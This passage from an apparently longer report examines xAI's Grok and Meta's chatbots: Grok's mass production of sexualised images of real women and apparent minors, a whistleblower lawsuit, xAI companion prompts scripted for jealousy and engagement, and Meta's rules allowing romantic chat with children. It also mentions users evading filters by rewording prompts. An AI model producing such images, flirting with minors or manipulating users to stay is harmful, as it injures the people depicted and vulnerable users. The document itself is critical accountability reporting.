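xAI soon had to fix Grok 4 too. When users asked its surname, it searched the web, found the MechaHitler jokes and answered with that name. When they asked its opinion on a contentious subject, it sometimes looked up what Musk had said. xAI added a line to the prompt saying that responses must come from Grok's "independent analysis" (Willison, 2025). The company had removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3 after the antisemitic posts, but by then a version of it was back in Grok 4's prompt, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reported. xAI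 evidently still wanted the policy and regarded the July 8 incident as a mistake in carrying it out.

xAI's written safety rules were vague about what had to happen before a release. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), a draft risk framework from February, stated an intention to build adequate safeguards into Grok before general release but left the thresholds for malicious use to a later version. In the August edition, xAI (2025) gave Grok's availability on X as an example of evaluating a model in real-world conditions, with staff monitoring how the public used it. On that view the July episode was part of the evaluation, and Stancil was one of the test subjects. The framework of June 2026 commits xAI (2026) to a full assessment of systemic risks at least once a year, with smaller evaluations possible in between.

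### Devin Kim's lawsuit

On June 9, 2026, former xAI engineer Devin Kim sued the company and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and by then xAI's parent, in a California state court, alleging that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns. *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Claims Journal, gives the main allegations. Kim joined in 2024 as an early hire and rose to a key leadership position within months. He says he complained repeatedly that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, "from fomenting discrimination to proliferating weapons of mass destruction."

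The complaint cites MechaHitler as proof that Kim was right. It adds that he later worked on reassessing Grok's political bias and discriminatory tendencies, according to *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report. In September 2025, Kim was due to present on AI safety to xAI's leadership. He says his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, abruptly fired him just before the presentation.

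Kim blames Ba rather than Musk. He says Musk expected xAI to carry out appropriate safety testing, and that Ba flouted those directives and rejected the safety mechanisms Kim asked for. This account helps Kim as a plaintiff because it casts him as an employee trying to carry out the owner's policy, but it could also be true. Musk has warned about dangerous AI for more than a decade, and he could want a chatbot that is rude about politicians but still refuses to help with a nerve agent. However, he launched Grok 4 himself when xAI had published nothing about its safety tests, so if he expected rigorous testing, he did not make the company publish evidence of it.

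If Kim's account is accurate, he was senior but had no veto, and he was dismissed before he could use his best remaining option, which was to go over his supervisor's head. As with Beiermeister's dismissal at OpenAI, the timing alone doesn't prove the motive, though the lawsuit may bring out messages showing when and why Ba made the decision. Kim is seeking damages and filed days before SpaceX was due to sell shares to the public, when bad publicity could hurt the company most, but neither fact makes his account false.

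xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters. The company had to face the subject on October 16, 2026, when the New York City Council compelled it by subpoena to send a witness to a hearing on AI safety. Kim testified too. He said that only three of xAI's 200 technical employees had worked on safety training in his time there, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. He also testified that his boss had dismissed safety work as useless because AI would kill everyone anyway, and that the company had pressed him to bypass safety features, Kang (2026) reported in *xAI Safety*. By then he was president of the Center for AI Safety, the organisation of the same Dan Hendrycks who had defended xAI's testing a year earlier. The two men's statements are compatible, because a company can run some tests for dangerous capabilities and still neglect safety.

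The company's witness, a government affairs manager named Gabriela Castillo Madrid, said under oath that she was unaware of Kim's dismissal and his allegations. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters afterwards that she did not believe her. Reports of the hearing mention no ruling or settlement in Kim's case.

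## xAI allows sexual images in Grok

In the summer of 2025, xAI was training Grok for sexual conversation while apologising for the chatbot's praise of Hitler. Six months later, Grok's account on X posted millions of sexualised pictures in less than two weeks. Many showed real women whose photographs strangers had asked Grok to alter, and some appeared to show children. xAI, which has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, blames users who broke its rules. Former employees say X's safety staff had warned managers that something like this could happen.

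The fullest inside account is *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 *Washington Post* investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. They interviewed more than half a dozen former X and xAI employees, some of them anonymous, and obtained internal documents. Musk, xAI and X did not respond to their detailed questions.

### Training Grok on explicit material

In spring 2025 xAI asked its human data team to sign a waiver. The team oversees hundreds of "AI tutors," who label Grok's outputs so that engineers can improve them. The waiver warned of "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content" that might traumatise people who worked with it. Two former employees confirmed receiving it, and the *Post* has a copy. The waiver alone proves little, since content moderators everywhere see disturbing material and should be warned about it. But human resources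 then told the team to ask job candidates whether they were comfortable with explicit material, and staff began hearing recordings of users' sexual conversations with Grok, some from inside Teslas. A manager said the team was training Grok to take part in such conversations at the time.

xAI changed its labelling rules too. Labels teach a model which outputs are good, so a model learns less about material that nobody labels. Three people told the *Post* that xAI had originally told several teams to skip sexual content for this reason. By summer 2025, two people said, that had changed. One of them, who worked on the image generator, heard that it was fine to label AI-generated nudes. This person had often seen requests to "undress" someone since the spring and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. The figure is one anonymous person's impression of the requests they happened to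 see, so it isn't worth much as a measurement. It does suggest that people at xAI knew about such requests at least six months before the scandal.

After leaving his government post in May, Musk was constantly at xAI's offices. Two people said he promoted a new metric in meeting after meeting: "user active seconds," which measured how long people spent talking to Grok. As a target, this metric favours permissiveness, because a refusal often ends a conversation and flirtation prolongs it. Grok was then dozens of places below ChatGPT in the app store rankings, which bothered Musk.

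Ani, a companion character that xAI released soon after Musk's return, suited the metric well. Ani looks like a young anime woman in a lace choker and a black dress. The *Post* found the character's instructions in the source code of Grok's website. xAI instructed Ani to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION," to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to be ready to "go full Literotica," a reference to an erotic fiction website. It instructed other companions to leave users "breathless and wanting more right now," and to add a question or a story if the conversation stalled.

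These instructions are probably the best evidence of xAI's motives, because staff wrote them to make the product work and did not expect outsiders to read them. The erotica can be defended on the same grounds as any other fiction for adults, but the jealousy is harder to defend because it is likely to make users feel bad about leaving.

The defence also assumes that the users are adults. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, tested Grok with accounts representing ages 13 to 17 for its assessment *Grok and @grok on X*. The website did not check ages, and the app accepted any birth date the tester entered. Grok's companion characters sent notifications inviting users back to sexual scenarios, and users could unlock clothing for the characters by returning day after day. xAI offered teenagers only one companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. In long conversations,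 Good Rudi began to answer in the adult characters' voices and with explicit content.

xAI introduced Spicy mode in August 2025, according to TechSpot. The setting belonged to Grok Imagine, the company's image and video generator, and let users turn AI-generated images into sexualised video clips, as Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, describes it. Musk later said that Grok's adult settings allowed "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans," about what an R-rated film may show.

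That policy is fairly moderate as written, but Grok had to judge from a picture or a few words whether a person was imaginary and an adult. According to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), Virginia's attorney general says the system prompt that xAI published told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words like "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean someone is underage. This is a poor rule for a tool that accepts photographs of strangers, though there is a case for it in fiction, where writers often call grown women girls and a model that always assumed a child would refuse many harmless requests.

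Business Insider (2025) reported in September that some xAI workers had come across AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) during their work. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, told the outlet that a company has "more gray areas" to police if it doesn't draw a hard line at unpleasant content.

### The warnings from X

People on X had been asking Grok to undress women since about June 2025, when a post drawing attention to the practice got more than 27 million views. In December, xAI merged its editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could alter a picture. According to The Independent, the feature for changing real photos launched on December 29.

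Two people told the *Post* that X's safety teams repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the company's AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, possibly breaking the law. They had reason to worry because platforms usually find CSAM by comparing uploads with a database of known illegal images, and a picture that Grok has just made is not in any database. Finding new images requires a classifier that analyzes the picture itself. X could run one on posts, but it would be much safer to stop Grok from making the images, which only xAI could do.

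xAI owned X by then, so the warnings did not even have to leave the company. Yet two people said X's safety teams found it hard to work out which xAI team to contact.

xAI's AI safety team had two or three employees for most of 2025, according to two people, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens in similar jobs. Devin Kim, the engineer suing xAI over his dismissal, similarly mentioned three safety-training staff in his testimony. The team was responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so it may not have considered bikini pictures its concern.

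A small group of senior leaders for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour held much of the remaining responsibility. Three of them announced in early December that they were leaving. The *Post* gives no reasons, and the departures may have been ordinary turnover at a company whose staff regularly worked nights and weekends. But they left xAI with fewer experienced people to deal with objections in the month when it put the editing tools on X.

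On this evidence, X's safety staff could only advise. A launch gate for the December merger, even without a veto, would have given them a meeting to attend and a named person to persuade. None of the former employees in the *Post*'s account describes one. However, these sources have left the company, and a manager who weighed the warnings and judged the risk acceptable might describe events differently.

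### Counting the images

On December 31 Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it. Requests for similar pictures then rose sharply. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* analysis, counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31, about 14 times as many.

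Users could often get Grok to alter a photo just by typing "Put her in a bikini," according to Common Sense Media. Grok then posted the altered photo publicly from its own account. David Thiel, the former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the *Post* that Grok was "completely unlike" other image-altering services. Grok produced more than 43,000 images in an average morning, while one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

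The most widely quoted figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted between December 29 and January 8. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) notes that it used AI to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the counts, from which anyone can repeat the calculation:

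| | In the sample | Share of 20,000 | Scaled to about 4.62 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sexualised images | 12,995 | 65.0% | 3,002,712 |
| Of these, probably showing children | 101 | 0.505% | 23,338 |

Each image in the sample thus represents about 231 on X. Over the eleven days, the 3 million images averaged 190 a minute, and the 23,338 images of children averaged one every 41 seconds, though the volume varied enormously during that period.

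For the larger figure, the usual formula for a random sample gives a 95% margin of error of only about 30,000 images either way, or 1%. The estimate for children is much rougher because it depends on only 101 images. Another sample of the same size might easily have contained 85 or 115, and the 95% range runs from about 19,000 to 28,000.

These margins don't include classification errors, which could be larger. If the process wrongly labelled one in a thousand of the other images as a sexualised child, that would add about 20 false cases to the sample, a fifth of the total. It could also have missed children who looked older, since nobody can reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old in a picture, especially one that AI has altered.

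The definition of a sexual image matters even more for CCDH's estimate of 3 million. CCDH counted an image as sexual if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual. That would include Musk's picture of himself in a bikini, a picture of an imaginary adult, or one that a woman had requested of herself. A great deal of the 3 million was non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude images of real people made or shared without their consent, but the estimate also covers other images.

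The *Times* made a separate and more cautious estimate. It used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content in 525,000 images from the first week of January, and reporters checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women. CCDH also counted men and children, which explains part of the gap. The two estimates are of the same order of magnitude, although the methods differed. This agreement matters because Musk's supporters have a reason to distrust CCDH's numbers. He sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January.

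Both estimates leave out whatever people made in private with Grok's app and website. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks CSAM, reported that people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator.

### Restrictions and retests

On January 8, or January 9 by some accounts, X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell significantly. A paywall has some value as a safety measure, since someone who has given a company their card details is easier to trace. But subscribers could still use Grok to undress people in images, and Grok's website still produced explicit images of real people for free, as Futurism noted, citing WIRED. Virginia later argued in its lawsuit that the change "simply made that generation profitable."

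On January 14 X announced two further limits, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Grok's account on X would no longer alter photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. Grok would also stop generating pictures of real people in bikinis and similar clothing where such pictures are illegal. The *Post* reported that xAI promised the same location-based blocking in the Grok app.

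The first limit mostly held. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikinis, though it would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The app and website were more permissive. The *Post* found that people in the United States could still make the forbidden kind of image in the app. This may not have broken X's promise, which applied only where the images were illegal, but it meant the promise did much less to protect American women from having their photos altered. On January 15, Common Sense Media found it was still relatively easy to make revealing deepfakes with a free account. Users got around the limits with less obvious wording or with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location.

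A later Reuters investigation found Grok still making sexualised images when users explicitly said that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). This is a worse failure than missing a euphemism, because the prompts left no doubt about the users' bad intent. In June 2026, WIRED found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). xAI removed the links WIRED had found, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported. Those images could have been made before the restrictions, so they are better evidence of poor moderation than of a generator that still complied. But in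 September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content, according to Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026).

xAI says it now screens every prompt before Grok makes an image and checks every result afterwards, and that it keeps adjusting these protections as abusers change tactics. That may well be true. A filter can stop most attempts and still let a determined tester through, and none of these retests measured how often Grok refused. They do show that the January announcements described the limits as firmer than they were.

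### What the company gained

Average daily downloads of the Grok app rose 72% worldwide between January 1 and 19, compared with the same days in December, according to figures the *Post* obtained from the market research firm Sensor Tower. Grok entered the top ten free apps in Apple's store. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said on January 6 that X had just had its highest engagement ever, but he did not mention the images.

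The *Post* treats the downloads as a sign that Musk's push had worked, but the figure doesn't show how many people wanted to undress others in images and how many had simply read about Grok in the news. Musk was also promoting a new version of the model, which could also have led to downloads. More than half of the 19 days came after X had put the feature behind a paywall, when the app and website had weaker limits than Grok's account on X, so some people may have downloaded the app to make images they could no longer get on X.

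Musk boasted that Grok was reaching number one "in one country after another" and reported that heavy use was slowing it down. Whatever the cause of the growth, a manager at xAI who wanted to argue in January that weak guardrails were bad for the company would have had to make that case while usage was rising.

### Musk's account and his former employees'

Musk said in January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok." He said Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and that the company fixes the bug immediately if "adversarial hacking" of prompts gets an unexpected result.

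Musk's first statement does not contradict CCDH's estimate, because CCDH counted sexualised images of children, and a child in a bikini or underwear is not naked. The statement is also about what he knew. The hacking explanation is weaker. Some users certainly did trade jailbreaks, and xAI may be right that the most explicit material required them. But typing "put her in a bikini" under a photo is not hacking. Grok publicly fulfilled millions of requests like this, and xAI took more than a week after Musk's post to limit it.

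Half of xAI's founders had left by February 2026. Musk said some of the departures were part of a restructuring to "improve speed of execution" that required parting with people. Two former employees gave The Verge a different explanation that month, which The Decoder summarises in *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. One said that many people at the company had become disillusioned with its focus on sexual content and lack of safety standards. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk deliberately pushed for a less restricted model because he saw safety measures as censorship.

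"Zero safety" is an exaggeration, since xAI had at least two or three people working on safety. Both sources were anonymous and may have left unhappily. Their claim about Musk's views is easier to believe, because he had been saying similar things about "woke" chatbots for years. Ashley St. Clair, a writer whose pictures users had asked Grok to sexualise, told the *Post* that Musk often showed her messages in which he told xAI's engineers to make Grok more "based." She said he could stop the abuse by himself. She had a child with Musk, which explains how she could have seen his messages, but they were in a custody dispute, which gives her a motive to blame him.

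After the scandal, xAI began recruiting for its safety team. One advertised job was to build models that detect abusive content, including content that endangers children. Safety staff presumably got this hiring approved more easily in February than they would have in November.

### Investigations by governments

Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January. Most other governments opened investigations, which move more slowly.

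Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal case a week later. In a February update, Ofcom (2026) said the Online Safety Act applies to images that users share with one another. The case could therefore cover the spread of images on X, but Ofcom said it could not use the case to investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok app, where journalists were finding weaker limits than on X. Ofcom was still demanding answers from xAI about the app's risks and considering whether to investigate its age checks for pornography. On the day of the update, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, opened its own investigation into X and xAI, including how xAI had developed Grok.

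In October Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content, according to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). It had found that some unverified accounts could reach pornography behind X's age gates, but this fault was not directly related to the Grok reports, and X had fixed it. Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional finding on the images and promised another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

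On January 26, the European Commission began investigating whether X had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, when it deployed Grok. The Commission said at the outset that the risks "seem to have materialised." The outcome was still pending on December 3, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Vergnolle calls the case a test of whether the EU can enforce its existing rules at all, since hardly anyone disputes that CSAM is illegal.

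In France, ministers reported X to prosecutors and called the content "manifestly illegal," according to Zeale. Vergnolle links to a March 2026 report in *Le Monde* that prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. That would be far more serious than negligence, and much harder to prove. Musk's posts and the record engagement are consistent with this suspicion, but they are equally consistent with Musk finding the pictures funny.

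California's attorney general opened an investigation in January. Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23 under their consumer protection laws. Both states allege that the companies misled the public about Grok's safeguards, which may be easier to prove than that xAI is legally the author of the images. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, also alleged that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature," and that xAI had removed standard protections to push a lagging product to tens of millions of new users. The suits draw heavily on press investigations, so a claim that appears in both a complaint and a newspaper may have only one source.

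According to Oregon, X and xAI together sent 116,850 reports of suspected child exploitation to the American clearing house for such reports in December 2025, and 220,234 in January 2026. The state treats the rise as evidence against Grok's safeguards, though it could also mean that the companies started looking harder. Silverman reports a more damaging allegation, that investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 reports xAI had sent since the beginning of 2025, because the rest lacked necessary information.

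The company replied that protecting children is "non-negotiable" and that people had made the images by deliberately violating its terms and "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards." It said it had acted promptly to tighten those safeguards.

### Lawsuits by people in the pictures

In March 2026 three plaintiffs brought a class action against xAI in a federal court in California over sexual images made from real photographs of them as minors. Their law firm, Lieff Cabraser, says a man used an app on his phone to make the pictures and videos, then traded them online for sexual images of other children. Police have arrested him. The complaint alleges that xAI licenses Grok to other companies' apps, which send users' requests to xAI's servers. If so, people could still make such images through those apps despite restrictions on X and in Grok's own app, unless xAI also enforced the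 restrictions on its servers.

In September a survivor of child sexual abuse alleged in a lawsuit that Grok had used photos of her to generate new illegal images (Robins-Early, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*, 2026). The suit also alleges that xAI trained Grok on CSAM (Tech Times UK, *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images*, 2026). No court has tested the claim, and Grok's output alone would not settle it. An image generator that has learned what children look like and what nude adults look like can combine the two without ever having been trained on an abuse image. A user might also have uploaded old photographs of the victim for Grok to alter. In that case xAI would have failed to screen uploads, a task for which the usual database of known images is well suited. Proof that xAI had trained on such photographs would probably have to come from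 the training data.

Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British parliament, is suing xAI in the High Court in London for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. Users had prompted Grok to make images of her after she criticised Musk and the chatbot. The material includes a video that she says showed her being chloroformed and prepared for a sexual assault. Asato filed the claim in June and in July asked for an order requiring "effective and permanent technical measures" against manipulated images of her (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). xAI may find it hard to protect only Asato, because it would have to recognise her face in any photo a user uploaded. The alternative is to stop altering photos of real people in this way altogether.

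xAI has gone to court as well. By November it had brought at least three federal lawsuits against users it accuses of making such images, the first of which Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) may have had in view in July. An X spokesperson had said in January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. There is nothing wrong with pursuing these users, and some of them have probably committed serious crimes. But a person who uploads a picture already has it, whereas these users had a photograph of someone with her clothes on until Grok altered it.

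## Meta permits romantic role-play in its chatbots

The X employees who worried about Grok's image tools could not work out which team at xAI to contact. Meta, by contrast, had written rules for its chatbots and a process for approving them, but the rules it approved allowed the bots to flirt with children. In August 2025 Meta confirmed that the document containing the rules was genuine but called the passages about children a mistake. Internal messages that became public five months later show that senior safety staff had objected to romantic chatbots in early 2024.

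Meta offers a general assistant, called Meta AI, and many AI characters with names and personalities, some of which act as friends or romantic partners. Both appear inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, which teenagers may join at 13. Unlike Character.AI, Meta already had young users when it introduced its chatbots.

### An exemption for romance

*The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025, citing people familiar with the decision, that Meta had exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content in chatbots. The exemption makes commercial sense, since a romantic companion that changes the subject whenever a user tries to kiss it would be a poor product. It also removes most of the ban's effect, because anyone who wants a sex scene can get one by playing a character in it. Under OpenAI's rules, a user who asked for the explicit train story got a fade to black, but by the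 *Journal*'s account, the same user could have got the explicit scene from Meta's chatbot by role-playing as one of the passengers.

Romantic role-play with chatbots is mostly a matter of taste for adults, but Meta's users include millions of teenagers. The *Journal*'s tests found overtly sexualised underage characters, and sexual role-play that was open to all ages and included graphic descriptions of children's bodies, according to LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, a copy of a Reuters report. Meta told the *Journal* that the tests were so manufactured that they were hypothetical, and denied that Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had resisted safeguards. Even so, it stopped accounts registered to minors from using Meta AI for sexual role-play. The tests show that the product allowed such conversations but not how often teenagers had them,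 so Meta may be right that they were rare.

Reuters later reported, in a passage quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams, that Zuckerberg had pressed for looser limits. Citing two unnamed people, Reuters said that in meetings in 2024 he scolded product managers for introducing digital companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment. These complaints were not an order to let chatbots flirt with thirteen-year-olds, but a product manager who has just been scolded for caution will probably hesitate to propose another restriction, even one that Zuckerberg would have accepted.

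Zuckerberg described his general attitude under oath when lawyers asked why he had lifted a temporary Instagram ban on filters that seemed to promote plastic surgery. The Answer Detroit's *New Mexico jurors watch Zuckerberg deposition in Meta child safety bellwether trial* quotes him as caring a lot about "not cracking down on the ways that people can express themselves." He added that the examples people gave him had not convinced him there was clear evidence of harm. Asking for such evidence is reasonable when a product has been in use for years. If he asked the same of staff who objected to a chatbot before its release, they could hardly ever persuade him, because nobody could have been harmed by it yet.

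### The content risk standards

The rules became public on August 14, 2025, when Jeff Horwitz described them for Reuters. The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards," was more than 200 pages long and covered both Meta AI and the characters. Staff and contractors used it when building and training the chatbots. Much of what Horwitz quotes consists of sample requests, with replies or pictures that the document labels acceptable or unacceptable.

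According to the document, an acceptable reply was not necessarily "ideal or even preferable," but this caveat offers less protection than it seems to. Suppose a 14-year-old tells a character that she is lonely, and a contractor has to judge a friendly reply and a flirtatious one. If both are acceptable, the contractor has no basis in the rules for rejecting the flirtatious reply. If the company also cares how long people keep chatting, that reply may well be chosen.

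Meta's rules allowed a bot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" but not to describe sexual actions to a child during role-play, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. A bot could also tell a child that he or she was attractive, and in one approved example it calls the body of a shirtless eight-year-old a masterpiece.

A further rule prohibited describing a child under 13 in terms that made the child sound sexually desirable. Meta does not allow children under 13 on its platforms. The rule, as Horwitz quotes it, therefore left out all the minors Meta does allow, those aged 13 to 17, unless another passage covered them. The distinction between sensual and sexual is also hard to maintain in a long conversation, where each reply can go slightly further than the last.

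The rest of the document mixed permissive and strict rules. It banned hate speech, but made an exception that let Meta AI write statements demeaning people for their race or other protected characteristics, including a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta AI could produce a false article claiming that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, provided it added that the claim was untrue. It could not give definitive medical, legal or financial advice. If someone asked for a picture of children fighting, it could show a boy punching a girl in the face, but not a realistic image of one small girl impaling another.

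Meta set particularly careful rules for images of Taylor Swift. The image generator had to refuse requests for her naked or with enormous breasts. If a user asked for her topless with her hands over her breasts, it could instead show her holding an enormous fish. Meta may have been more careful here than in its rules on children because a famous singer has lawyers and people would recognise her, whereas a child's private chat was unlikely to reach a newspaper. This is a guess, because Horwitz does not report the reasoning behind the rules.

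Evelyn Douek, who studies platforms' speech rules at Stanford Law School, told Reuters she was puzzled that Meta would allow some of this material, such as the passage on race. She distinguished between a platform letting a user post something troubling and the platform producing it itself. Meta's staff had spent years deciding which posts to leave up, where a tolerant rule protects users' speech. They may have carried that tolerance over to chatbots, whose text no user had written.

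### The reviewers approved it

According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the standards, as had its chief ethicist. In the cases of Google's Bard and Grok's image tools, by contrast, staff had objected. Giving Meta's reviewers a veto would therefore not have helped.

Horwitz's list of approvers does not mention child safety staff separately. They may have taken part through the public policy department, or Meta may not have asked them. Whether they were consulted matters because a lawyer or an engineer could approve the document in good faith without deciding whether a chatbot should court a child. A lawyer mainly checks whether the company could be liable, and an engineer mainly checks whether contractors can apply the document consistently.

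Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He said Meta's policies prohibit content that sexualises children and sexualised role-play between adults and minors, but admitted that the company had enforced them inconsistently. Meta may have approved the examples by mistake. The document is more than 200 pages long, and its approvers, including the chief ethicist named on the cover, may have read the principles closely but hardly read the examples, such as the one about the eight-year-old.

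The permission for romantic talk seems to have been deliberate. The same document separately prohibited describing sexual acts and set an age threshold for describing children's bodies, which suggests that somebody had thought about the limits. The messages from New Mexico's lawsuit make an accident even less likely, because they show that Meta was planning romantic chatbots for teenagers.

### What safety staff asked for

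New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over the dangers of its social networks to children, before most of the debate about chatbots. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, later sought chatbot records as well. Meta objected that producing them was "entirely infeasible" so close to trial, but Torrez won the dispute at a hearing on November 7, 2025, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). On January 26, 2026, a week before the trial, emails and messages that the state's lawyers had selected from those records became public.

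In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to create and market romantic AI companions under 18 for adults. Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block adults from creating such characters because "it sexualizes minors." Sinha and Davis were two of the most senior people responsible for child safety at Meta, and they put their objection in writing around the time the chatbots came out.

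They may have persuaded Zuckerberg on that point. In February 2024 an employee, whose name the filing redacts, relayed that Zuckerberg thought adults should not be able to use underage characters for romance, and that the bots should not have sexually "explicit" conversations with at least younger teens. Yet the *Journal* found sexualised underage characters more than a year later. Meta had apparently accepted the objection but failed to keep such characters off its service. Even after a safety chief wins an argument about policy, someone has to build the classifier and check that it works.

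Other decisions went against the safety staff. According to a summary of a February 20, 2024 meeting, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed," to present its approach in terms of "general principles of choice and non-censorship," and to let adults have "racier conversation on topics like sex." He had also rejected parental controls for the chatbots, according to messages between two employees that March. One wrote that they had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off," but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision." According to the same exchange, staff were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s would be allowed to use.

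Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, also thought the approach unwise. He feared that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions and asked in an email, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for." He predicted a public backlash, and one followed. The same argument about reputation had kept Google's chatbot off the market, but it did not prevail at Meta, even though Clegg was among the company's most powerful executives.

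Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents in the January filing. An employee relayed his views in one message, and a note-taker summarised them in another document. The evidence on parental controls is weaker, since it is one employee's account of what the AI group's leaders said Zuckerberg had decided. Managers who want to end an argument sometimes exaggerate how firmly the chief executive has settled it. Still, the accounts broadly agree with one another and with what Reuters' sources said.

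Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture." He said even those documents show Zuckerberg directing that explicit AIs not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create underage AIs for romance. The documents do show both, and the wish for racier conversation concerned adults.

But these instructions are compatible with the leaked standards. A ban on explicit conversation still allows romance that stops short of sex, and the standards set almost exactly that limit for children. The phrase "at least younger teens" also left unclear whether a 16-year-old could have an explicit conversation. The people writing the rules could have concluded that romance with minors was permissible even if Zuckerberg approved none of the examples.

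The safety staff therefore seem to have had only an advisory role. The documents suggest that they pushed hard, but the AI group could answer that the chief executive had decided. Sinha, Davis and Clegg did not comment to Reuters, so it is unclear whether they see the eventual outcome as a compromise or a defeat.

### Meta tightens the rules for teenagers

Meta removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children in August 2025, after Horwitz had sent it questions and shortly before he published. It left other passages that Reuters had flagged unchanged and declined to release the revised document. Senator Edward J. Markey's office, which had also written to Zuckerberg about chatbots in September 2023, sent a letter citing the timing as evidence that Meta had no regard for child safety. Meta's own safety staff had tried to restrict the bots, so that claim is too sweeping.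 It is fair to conclude that Horwitz's questions led Meta to make, within days, a change that those staff had been unable to get.

Later that month Meta introduced interim rules for its chatbots to avoid inappropriate romantic conversations with teenagers, as well as discussions of self-harm, disordered eating and suicide. In October the company announced the parental controls that Zuckerberg had reportedly rejected the year before. According to Fortune (2025), parents would be able to block particular characters, or turn off one-on-one chats with all of them, from early 2026. They would also get "insights" into what their children discussed, but not the full conversations. They would not be able to turn off Meta AI, which the company said would remain available with age-appropriate protections. This was less than the employees had asked for in March 2024, which was for parents to be able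 to turn generative AI off.

Before those controls arrived, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its characters. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* reported that the suspension applied to teen accounts and to people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age prediction marked as probable teenagers. Both groups could still use the Meta AI assistant.

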